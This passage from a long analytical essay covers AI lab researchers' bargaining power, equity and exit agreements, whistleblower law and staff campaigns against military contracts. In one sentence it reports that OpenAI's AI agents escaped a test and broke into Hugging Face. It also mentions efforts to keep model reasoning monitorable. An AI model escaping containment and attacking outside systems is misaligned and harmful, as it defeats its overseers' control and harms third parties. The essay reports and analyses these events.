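OpenAI may have gone through something similar in 2024. According to Fortune, about half of its safety staff had left within a few months by August. Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, joined Anthropic. When objectors leave, support for a protest among the remaining staff can fall even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 people in a safety team of 100 object to a company's plans. If 50 people leave, 45 of them objectors, only 15 of the remaining 50 object, and support falls from 60 per cent to 30 per cent.

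Turner had judged Jeff Dean the person at Google most able to change the company's position on military work. In August 2026 Dean announced that he was leaving to found a start-up with several other leading researchers. The Week's *Google* (2026) quotes press commentary that attributes his departure to plentiful venture funding and the chance to run his own company. Alphabet invested in the start-up, so he seems to have left on good terms, and his departure is not evidence of a protest against the Pentagon deal. It still deprived staff who opposed the deal of a powerful ally.

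Departures can also put pressure on a company if its leaders fear that more will follow. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Critics who move to a rival may also gain influence there. But colleagues who stay benefit only if managers learn why people are leaving and believe that a change of policy would stop the departures.

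### Freedom to publish and speak as part of pay

Some researchers want to publish their work and speak openly about it, and may accept less money from an employer who lets them. The economist Scott Stern tested this idea in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), a study of job offers to biologists with recent doctorates.

Stern compared different job offers to the same scientist, because the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom, which could hide the trade-off between the two in a comparison across scientists. Employers who let scientists pursue and publish their own research tended to offer lower pay. This suggests that scientists will accept lower pay for that freedom, although they may value it partly because publications help their careers.

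If an AI researcher turns down $1 million a year at a secretive lab for $900,000 at an otherwise identical open one, openness is worth at least $100,000 a year to her. If the open lab later stops her from publishing, it has in effect cut her pay by at least that much. She then has a reason to complain or leave even if her salary stays the same.

Published work also shows rival labs how good a researcher is, which improves her job prospects elsewhere. A demand for openness can therefore serve her financial interest as well as her principles.

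Labs do offer this kind of freedom. Curi says the perks of elite researchers include loose rules about posting on X, where researchers praise their own work and criticise rivals. On 11 September 2026, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

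But a company can take this freedom away more easily than it can take back vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He also thought that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what researchers could publish. He was a critic of the company and spoke after leaving it, but his complaint concerned the kind of freedom that Stern's scientists seemed willing to accept lower pay for.

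### Researchers' influence on company policy

In October 2026 Curi wrote that some researchers had become nearly as influential in the debate over AI safety and regulation as Altman or Amodei. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Brockman had also dropped his planned political donation. At Anthropic, researchers had complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

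People outside the companies noticed the pressure too. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

Most of these claims come from people with a reason to exaggerate. Employees may like to think they changed their company's position, and an official frustrated with OpenAI may find it convenient to blame its researchers. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said the company's policy ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology.

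Executives may instead have been responding to events. Sources close to the companies told Curi that leaders had adapted as the political backlash against AI grew and safety incidents drew more scrutiny. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times reported that by the end of September the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, and executives from six companies had signed a voluntary safety pledge with President Trump. Pressure from researchers is unlikely to be the main reason for the pledge, because the signatories included Nvidia and xAI, which have not been centres of staff protest.

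Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of researchers' influence, because the government was pushing the company in the other direction. But Anthropic's leaders had their own objections to some military uses, so it is hard to know how they would have acted with a more compliant staff. The two explanations can also both be true, since an incident such as the Hugging Face attack gives researchers a stronger argument, and executives may listen sooner if they fear resignations as well as regulators.

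Opposing a Pentagon deal put revenue at risk, which went slightly against the financial interest of Anthropic staff who held shares. The effect of OpenAI's support for the state bills on its employees' finances is harder to judge, because audits could delay products but might also reassure customers.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal identified them as Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. In September Balesni had estimated the chance that AI would kill all humans at above 10 per cent.

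Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI later alleged a pattern of misconduct without giving details, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

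The researchers described three different situations:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The rules for the investigation were still developing, and he said he had tried to follow them as they stood.
- **Wang** said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She had once opened a sensitive message by accident, and said she told the executive within minutes.
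- **Balesni** had been discussing with people at other companies how to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that humans could monitor it. He said that senior OpenAI staff knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The researchers also denied leaking information to a news site about a new OpenAI model that was supposedly harder to monitor. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers had their reputations to protect, and OpenAI had reason to avoid appearing to punish critics. Wang confirmed that she opened a message not meant for her, but whether that justified dismissal depends on details OpenAI has not published.

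OpenAI had taken similar action in 2024, when it dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that nobody at OpenAI could tell what was allowed if conduct that was normal in September could lead to dismissal in October. According to Forlini, Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". This evidence is second-hand, since none of the three still worked at OpenAI, and the letter gives no example of a colleague who stayed silent.

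However, the fear they describe would make sense. The employee with $2 million in unvested shares, who values acting on her conscience at $25,000, signs a petition when she puts the risk of dismissal at 1 per cent, because her expected loss is only $20,000. If the dismissals lead her to raise that estimate to 5 per cent, her expected loss becomes $100,000 and she stays silent. She might react this way even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because she does not know what those reasons were.

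The three researchers probably had good outside options. Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found the safety organisation Apollo Research. OpenAI dismissed them anyway. It may have thought that keeping people it no longer trusted was riskier than losing them. Losing safety researchers may also delay a commercial model less than losing the people who train it. An accusation of mishandling secrets could also weaken a researcher's outside options, because rival labs have their own secrets to protect.

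The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the organisation, to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to tell staff clearly how they may work with outsiders. It did not ask the company to reinstate or compensate the three. Their financial interest was mixed, because criticism of OpenAI could reduce the value of any shares they still held, but clearing their names could help them find work.

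### Who has this power, and whether automation will reduce it

Most technology workers have much less bargaining power than the researchers whom labs compete to hire. SignalFire (2026) put technology hiring at 75 per cent of its pre-pandemic level. Walker wrote that pay for AI and machine learning engineers had risen by more than 30 per cent in a year, while the average start-up employee hired in 2025 received a package half the size of packages in 2022.

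Power is uneven within the labs too, which is why Turner concentrated his campaign on Dean. Staff whom a company could replace individually have to act in large numbers to have the same effect, which is one reason to form a union or organise a petition. They may also depend on a few senior colleagues, who may have different goals, to take up their cause.

AI that can do research could weaken researchers' bargaining power. If a lab can use AI systems to cover for a researcher who leaves, it loses less when she goes, and therefore less on average by ignoring her. In the earlier example, her departure would cost the company $50 million. If automation reduced that to $5 million, the average cost of ignoring her would fall from $10 million to $1 million. Rival labs would also need her less, so her outside option would be worse.

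The effect may not be the same for everyone. A scientist who decides which experiments a thousand AI agents should run could become more valuable, while colleagues who used to run the experiments become easier to replace. Even fewer people would then have bargaining power. SignalFire found in June 2026 that the predicted collapse in software engineering jobs had not happened, but that is weak evidence about researchers at the labs. Researchers who expect their bargaining power to decline have a reason to use it soon, whether they want higher pay or slower development.

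## What speaking out costs, and who has paid

A researcher who resigns from a frontier lab loses her unvested shares whether or not she criticises it, but other terms in her contract may increase her loss if she does. Suppose she holds $4 million in shares, half of them unvested. Leaving quietly costs her $2 million. If the company can also cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticise it, speaking out after she leaves could cost her the other $2 million.

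### How contracts discourage criticism

A confidentiality agreement prohibits employees from revealing company secrets, such as unpublished test results. A non-disparagement agreement is broader because it prohibits criticism even when every fact behind it is public. Both can last long after the job ends.

A private lab can also exclude a former employee from every tender offer, leaving her with shares she cannot sell. Current employees risk dismissal, which can cost them far more than any fall in the share price that their criticism might cause.

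Some former employees speak out even when they still depend financially on the company they left. Roytburg (2026), in *I'm just stuck*, interviewed Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. He had about $700,000 in shares, a large part of his wealth, and could not sell them until OpenAI had listed and a further waiting period had passed. He still said publicly that frontier labs were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell when they could. If investors had believed him, his own shares would have lost value. But Ho was questioning the labs' business prospects, not their safety, and he hoped to sell them data through a company he was starting.

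### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. According to the passage Willison quotes, they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. Companies often offer severance pay in return for such a promise, but OpenAI was offering only equity that employees had already earned.

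Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Days later, Vox published internal documents that made it harder to believe that he had not known. A standard letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose their vested units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month before.

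Altman signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity. These allowed OpenAI to reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed, and to decide who could take part in tender offers. By signing, he formally approved these terms, though he may not have read every clause.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases Vox examined, the exit documents expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. Most people signed. When one former employee refused and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he would be ineligible for future tender offers. Altman could therefore truthfully say that the company had never taken anyone's shares, even though it had threatened to make them almost impossible to sell.

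Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he wrote that he was not yet sure what he would say. TIME puts the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million. He estimated at the time that it made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with about $350,000. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

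OpenAI backed down on 23 May and told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. Under those terms, Kokotajlo kept the equity he had been prepared to lose. The company also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and released former staff from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the release as covering most former staff.

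OpenAI still controlled share sales. In late May a former employee asked the company by email whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers (quoted by TechBullion), and in June CNBC (2024) reported that current and former staff were worried about being excluded. That month OpenAI told employees that both groups could now take part equally. In the December 2024 sale, current employees had priority if too many people wanted to sell, but the change was still substantial. Fortune (2024) noted that even Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run OpenAI's main rival, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned.

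If OpenAI listed on the stock market, it would lose most of its control over share sales, as Anthropic did when it listed. But the industry still uses non-disparagement clauses, and DeepMind staff were objecting to theirs in 2026.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 12 days after OpenAI gave way, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies knew much more than the public about the dangers of their systems and had little obligation to share what they knew. They said employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. Whistleblower laws offered little help because they mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

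They asked the companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. Current and former staff would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Staff could also raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
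4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth request went furthest, but the signatories accepted that once a company had a proper anonymous channel, people should use it first.

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

Eleven of the 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI, and all four who still worked there withheld their names. The only current employee to sign openly, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. Fear of retaliation would explain this, because OpenAI's current staff could lose their jobs, their unvested shares and access to future share sales. But 13 people are too few to establish a pattern.

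Two former OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous, even though the company had just promised not to take back vested equity. They may have doubted the promise or worried about future employers, or OpenAI may not have released them from their non-disparagement agreements.

The letter's first request would have protected the signatories' own shares, but accusing their companies of putting profit before safety could have made those shares less valuable. The letter is therefore weak evidence about whether they acted for reasons other than money.

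### What a financial sacrifice can prove

How much a costly signal proves depends on what the person could gain as well as what she could lose. Let *c* be the money a person expects to lose by speaking out and *r* the value of any personal reward, such as fame or a better job. Let *v* be the value she places on acting for any other reason, including conscience, loyalty or anger. She speaks out if

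*r* + *v* > *c*.

Someone who cares only about personal rewards has a *v* of zero and speaks out only if *r* is greater than *c*. If a person speaks out when *c* is greater than *r*, her other motives must be worth at least *c* − *r*.

Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence by this standard. Suppose he thought OpenAI had an even chance of carrying out its threat, for an expected loss of $1 million, and valued the likely benefit to his reputation at $100,000. His other motives must then have been worth at least $900,000 to him. OpenAI's later retreat does not reduce that figure, because he could not have counted on it when he refused.

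The calculation does not show what those motives were. He may have feared the consequences of advanced AI, distrusted OpenAI's leaders or objected to a lifelong ban on criticism. He was unsure what he wanted to say, which suggests that he valued the freedom to speak for its own sake. A sacrifice also does not show that the person is right about the danger, since people can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief.

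### Former staff against OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked a federal judge to accept an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit. They opposed the company's plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that they accused OpenAI of abandoning the non-profit mission that had attracted them.

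One of them, Todor Markov, told Goldman that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won, because much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity. The brief therefore went against his financial interest and that of any other signatory who still owned shares.

However, Markov's expected loss was probably much smaller than his possible loss. If a signatory owned $1 million in OpenAI shares that a Musk victory would have halved in value, and the brief made that victory 2 percentage points more likely, the expected loss from signing was $10,000. Kokotajlo's expected loss in the earlier example is 100 times as large. Kokotajlo could choose whether to risk his equity, whereas Musk's lawsuit would have put Markov's shares at risk even if he hadn't signed the brief.

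Markov was also working at Anthropic, and if he owned shares in the company, damage to OpenAI might have raised their value and offset part of his loss. He may also have acted out of anger. In his statement to the court, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about the exit agreements. He seems to have been concerned for OpenAI's mission as well, and either motive can lead someone to accept a financial loss.

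Less than two weeks later, nine former OpenAI employees joined more than 20 other people in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reports that OpenAI had to complete it by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion investment, so blocking the restructuring could have hurt anyone with OpenAI shares. When the company pointed out that some of its critics now worked at Anthropic, the group behind the letter replied that none of these nine did. A financial interest in Anthropic is therefore a less plausible explanation for their signatures than for Markov's. But it is unclear how many of them still owned OpenAI shares and so could have lost money.

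These campaigns drew on a small group. Five former OpenAI employees put their names to the Right to Warn letter, twelve to the brief and nine to the letter to the attorneys general. Those 26 signatures came from only 17 people, two of whom, Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, signed all three.

The financial damage Markov feared did not happen. Musk lost the case, and OpenAI's valuation kept rising.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

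Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after four months. In Axios' *Scoop*, he said his first shares would have vested after six months. His posts announcing his departure reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives".

If he had waited until November, he would have received his first shares shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing. He has not disclosed the size of his grant. If it was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, staying two more months would have brought him $500,000. That figure is a better measure of his sacrifice than the full $4 million, because he would have had to work more than three more years to earn the rest. A person who cared mainly about money and was free to choose the date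 would have waited.

The timing also helps to counter a common suspicion that AI companies talk about catastrophe partly to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that this was a "marketing stunt" and told Axios that he had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

He still owned OpenAI shares, which could lose value if his warning led to regulation or frightened investors, but could gain value if it damaged Anthropic more than OpenAI or convinced investors that AI was about to become extremely powerful. He is unlikely to have planned to help OpenAI at Anthropic's expense, since he criticized OpenAI too. But he had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, and the shares he earned there may have made it easier to give up those at Anthropic.

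Coxon's decision therefore shows that something mattered more to him than his first Anthropic shares. He said it was the pressure to race, combined with the growing difficulty of monitoring AI models. His conduct fits that explanation, but it would also fit a wish for public attention or a job he could not bear for another two months. His warning was about where competition would lead, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors.

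Axios contrasts him with other researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Their departures are weaker evidence, but they still gave up salaries and any unvested shares. Because shares vest in stages, almost anyone who leaves has recently received some and would soon have received more. A person who waits for a vesting date wants the money, which she may need to support herself while she campaigns, but waiting doesn't show that her concerns are false.

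Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), stayed at the company but said publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He risked dismissal and a lower share price at the coming listing, though neither was certain, and he may have judged that Anthropic would tolerate his remarks. His reply is still useful evidence because a senior employee admitted something that could embarrass the company two months before it sold shares to the public.

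### People who stayed silent

The public record consists almost entirely of people who spoke out despite the cost. Suppose 100 former employees want to criticise a lab, and the amounts they would give up to do so are spread evenly between $0 and $2.5 million. If speaking out cost each of them $2 million and brought no reward, only 20 would do it, compared with 90 if it cost $250,000. The 20 who accept the higher cost are more convincing as individuals, but an outsider might wrongly conclude that the other 80 had no complaint.

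Studying only the people who spoke out would make money seem less important than it is. Kokotajlo is well known because he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, while the former employees who signed promised not to mention it. The effect of these contracts therefore stayed hidden until someone spoke about them or leaked them. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal's research on stock options had a similar problem with undiscovered fraud.

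But some people leave without comment because they have no complaint, dislike publicity or think that speaking out would achieve nothing, so silence does not prove fear. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo described the departure of nearly half of the company's long-term safety staff as people giving up individually, not as a coordinated protest. Contracts may have kept some of them quiet, but discouragement alone could have done so too.

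The Right to Warn letter appeared so soon after OpenAI withdrew its threat that the two may be connected. But only five former OpenAI staff gave their names, far fewer than one would expect if the threat had been the main obstacle to coming forward. The Vox reports had also drawn attention to the subject and given critics a reason to organise, so the timing alone doesn't show how many people had stayed silent because of the exit agreements.

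### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws make speaking out less risky by forbidding employers to retaliate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, raised the same concern as the Right to Warn signatories that these laws focus on illegal conduct. A lab could, for example, release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The report suggested that lawmakers consider protecting people who report a wider range of risks in good faith. It added that covering contractors would improve accountability but would require companies to set up more reporting channels.

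California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking that framework can be a legal violation. They must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and they may not use contracts to prevent the disclosures the act protects. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

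The act's protection is narrow, covering employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents but not contractors or most of the engineers who build the models. Covered employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Other employees have to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

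SB 53 also limits its protection to employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, the public, or outside evaluators such as METR, with which Korbak had been working before OpenAI dismissed him. Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon would not be protected either. The law partly meets the Right to Warn signatories' request for an anonymous channel, but does not give them the right to warn the public.

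A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and independent contractors throughout the United States who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Those who suffered retaliation could seek their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and employment contracts could not waive these rights.

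The bill would still protect reports to the government and within the company, but not posts on social media. A researcher worried about a general race between labs might also struggle to show a danger specific enough to qualify for protection. Neither chamber of Congress had passed the bill by the end of 2025, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

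## Professional identity and the campaigns against military use

Some people turn down profitable work because they believe nobody in their profession should do it. Staff at Google and OpenAI have repeatedly asked their employers to refuse military contracts, and some gave similar reasons. Economists and psychologists have tried to explain how belonging to a group can lead people to act against their financial interest.

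### Identity as a cost

In *Economics and Identity* (2000), the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton introduced a theory that assumes people place themselves in social categories, such as "soldier" or "engineer", and that each category has norms for how its members should behave. Breaking their own category's norms makes people uncomfortable, and they will give up money to avoid that discomfort.

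In *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (2005), they applied the theory to work. In slightly simplified notation, a worker's well-being is

*U* = ln *y* − *e* + *I* − *t*|*n* − *e*|.

Here *y* is her income, *e* is her effort and *I* is the satisfaction she gets from belonging to her category. The norm *n* is the effort that people in her category ought to make, and *t* measures how much she minds departing from it.

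The same reasoning can apply to a researcher's choice of projects. Because the formula uses the logarithm of income, an extra dollar matters less to someone who already earns a lot. A $50,000 bonus for joining a weapons project adds about 0.22 to the well-being of a researcher on $200,000 a year, but only about 0.02 for one on $2 million. If discomfort with the project would lower each researcher's well-being by 0.1, only the lower-paid one would accept. High pay could therefore make it easier to follow a professional norm. But losing half their income would hurt both researchers equally, so a threat to a large share of someone's pay is just as powerful at high incomes.

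The theory risks being circular. If a researcher refuses the project, one can say that she identified strongly with her profession, and if she accepts, that she did not. Testing the theory requires evidence of which group she identified with before she chose.

### Identity as a predictor of protest

Psychologists usually measure identification with a group by asking people how attached they feel to it. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined earlier studies of three possible causes of protest: identification with a group, a sense that the group has suffered an injustice, and a belief that it can succeed by acting together. In the paper's model, identification leads people to protest both directly and by making them more likely to feel the injustice and believe in success.

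Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covered 182 independent samples.

| Possible cause | Samples | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Identification with a group | 64 | 10,051 |
| Perceived injustice | 65 | 15,855 |
| Belief in success | 53 | 12,758 |

Each of the three had a medium-sized effect, even after the researchers allowed for the other two. In psychology, a medium correlation is conventionally about 0.3, which leaves about 90 per cent of the differences between people unexplained. Identifying with a movement had a stronger effect than identifying with the disadvantaged group it represents, so a woman's attachment to feminism predicts her participation better than her attachment to women in general.

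Most of the underlying studies only measured identification and support for protest by questionnaire, so they cannot show which came first. Taking part in a protest may also strengthen a person's attachment to the cause. A smaller number of experiments and longitudinal studies did support a causal effect.

Many studies also measured what people said they would do. Stating an intention carries no risk, while signing a real petition may. Suppose 80 per cent of employees who strongly identify as responsible scientists say they would sign, compared with 40 per cent of their colleagues. If fear of dismissal then stops nine out of ten willing people in each group, only 8 per cent and 4 per cent sign, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 40 percentage points to 4.

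Stated intentions are some evidence of later action. Van Zomeren and colleagues cite a study of Dutch farmers whose stated intentions predicted whether they joined protests two years later. Akfırat, Uysal and Bayrak (2021), in *Social identification and collective action participation in the internet age*, combined 46 studies of protests organised partly online, with 18,242 participants. They found that the link between identification and collective action did not differ significantly between studies of intentions and studies of actual behaviour. The link was much stronger for newly formed groups than for existing ones.

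A more basic difficulty is that the 2008 meta-analysis covered only protest against a group's own disadvantage, but well-paid researchers who oppose a weapons contract are mostly acting for other people. In *Toward a Comprehensive and Potentially Cross-Cultural Model* (2021), Agostini and van Zomeren added moral conviction as a fourth motive, which fits these campaigns better.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

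All the campaigns in the table below asked an employer to give up military revenue. The shares are approximate because most use the company's total workforce as the denominator, including people who do not work on AI.

| Campaign | Signatories | Share of staff | Outcome | Likely effect on signatories' wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, April 2018 | 3,000 | 3.5% of Alphabet | Google did not renew the contract | Very small loss |
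| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | 200 | 5% of DeepMind | Google dropped its weapons pledge nine months later | Very small loss |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", by 28 February 2026 | 573 at Google, 93 at OpenAI | 0.3% of Alphabet, 1–2% of OpenAI | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon | Very small loss at Google, possibly larger at OpenAI |
| Letter on classified work, April 2026 | About 600 | 0.3% of Alphabet | Google signed the deal within days | Very small loss |
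| DeepMind union drive, 2025 onwards | Membership not published | Unknown | Awaiting a ballot | Mixed |

Project Maven used machine learning to analyse footage from military drones. Google's role became public in March 2018, and in the April letter staff asked the company to withdraw. Belfield records that in June Google announced it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, including a promise not to develop AI for weapons. In October it also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said JEDI might conflict with its new principles, but also that it lacked some of the required government certifications, so staff pressure may not have been decisive.

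The signatories had little money at stake. Press reports at the time suggested that Maven could eventually bring Google $250 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue of about $137 billion. If the share price had fallen by the same proportion, an employee with $500,000 in shares would have lost about $900. The few people who resigned in protest gave up much more.

A professional norm against such work already existed. A 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, gathered 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers. Belfield also cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers overall. AI workers may have had stronger principles, but they could also find new jobs more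 easily. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

The victory lasted less than seven years. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that 200 DeepMind staff urged the company in May 2024 to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google instead removed its promise on weapons and surveillance. Its leaders argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should work with governments that share their values. An engineer who accepts this argument may believe that a responsible professional helps defend her country. Professional identity can therefore lead staff to support or oppose military work, depending on the norms they have absorbed.

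### Rivals' employees who backed Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* noted that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

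In "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of those two companies asked their leaders to support Anthropic's limits. An OpenAI employee who cared only about her shares had reason to want the opposite, because OpenAI could win the military revenue and a major competitor would be weaker. Loyalty to OpenAI or its founders would also have been a reason to take the business. Professional identity explains the letter better, since researchers at rival labs attend the same conferences, read one another's papers and often used to be colleagues.

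The letter may also have helped create the identity it appealed to. Its organisers wanted employees of competing companies to see themselves as one group, and Akfırat and colleagues' results suggest that people's attachment to such a new group is closely linked to participation. But nobody surveyed the signatories about their loyalties before they signed.

Other motives could also explain why staff at other companies signed. Some may have feared that a government able to punish Anthropic would punish their own employer next. Others may have hoped to work at Anthropic one day, and Google staff had a small indirect stake in its success. The financial sacrifice was again modest. OpenAI staff had more to lose than Google staff if their company refused the Pentagon, but one signature was very unlikely to determine whether it did.

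The letter did not stop either company. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early May, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to provide AI to the Pentagon on similar terms. Google's deal covered "any lawful purpose". A Google spokeswoman said the company still opposed domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google's leaders thus endorsed a norm close to the signatories' but accepted a contract that critics said would do little to enforce it.

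The April letter to Pichai went further and asked him to refuse all classified military work. Most Google employees would have no way to check how the military used a model on a classified network. The signatories wrote that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). They base a duty on the work they do, which is almost the definition of a professional norm. The letter is also a public statement written to persuade.

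The Next Web reported that more than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed. They probably owned more Alphabet shares than junior colleagues, but had little to lose through the share price. Google was already one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. An equal split would bring it up to $2.25 billion over several years, compared with annual revenue of more than $400 billion.

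In April 2026, 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's workforce signed, less than a tenth of the share that signed the Maven letter. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. In van Zomeren and colleagues' model, people are less likely to join a campaign they expect to fail, even if they care as much as before. Fear of dismissal would also have discouraged employees from signing.

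Part of the fall may come from how the share is calculated. Alphabet more than doubled its workforce in those eight years, and most of the April signatories worked with Google's AI systems. If 20,000 employees did such work, 600 signatories would be 3 per cent of them, close to the Maven figure.

The July 2026 petition for protection against layoffs drew 4,500 signatures, more than seven times as many as the April letter. This suggests that more Google employees will act on a threat to their own jobs than on a professional norm. The comparison is imperfect because the July petition had the backing of union leaders across the country and concerned the whole workforce, not mainly people in AI.

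### The DeepMind union drive

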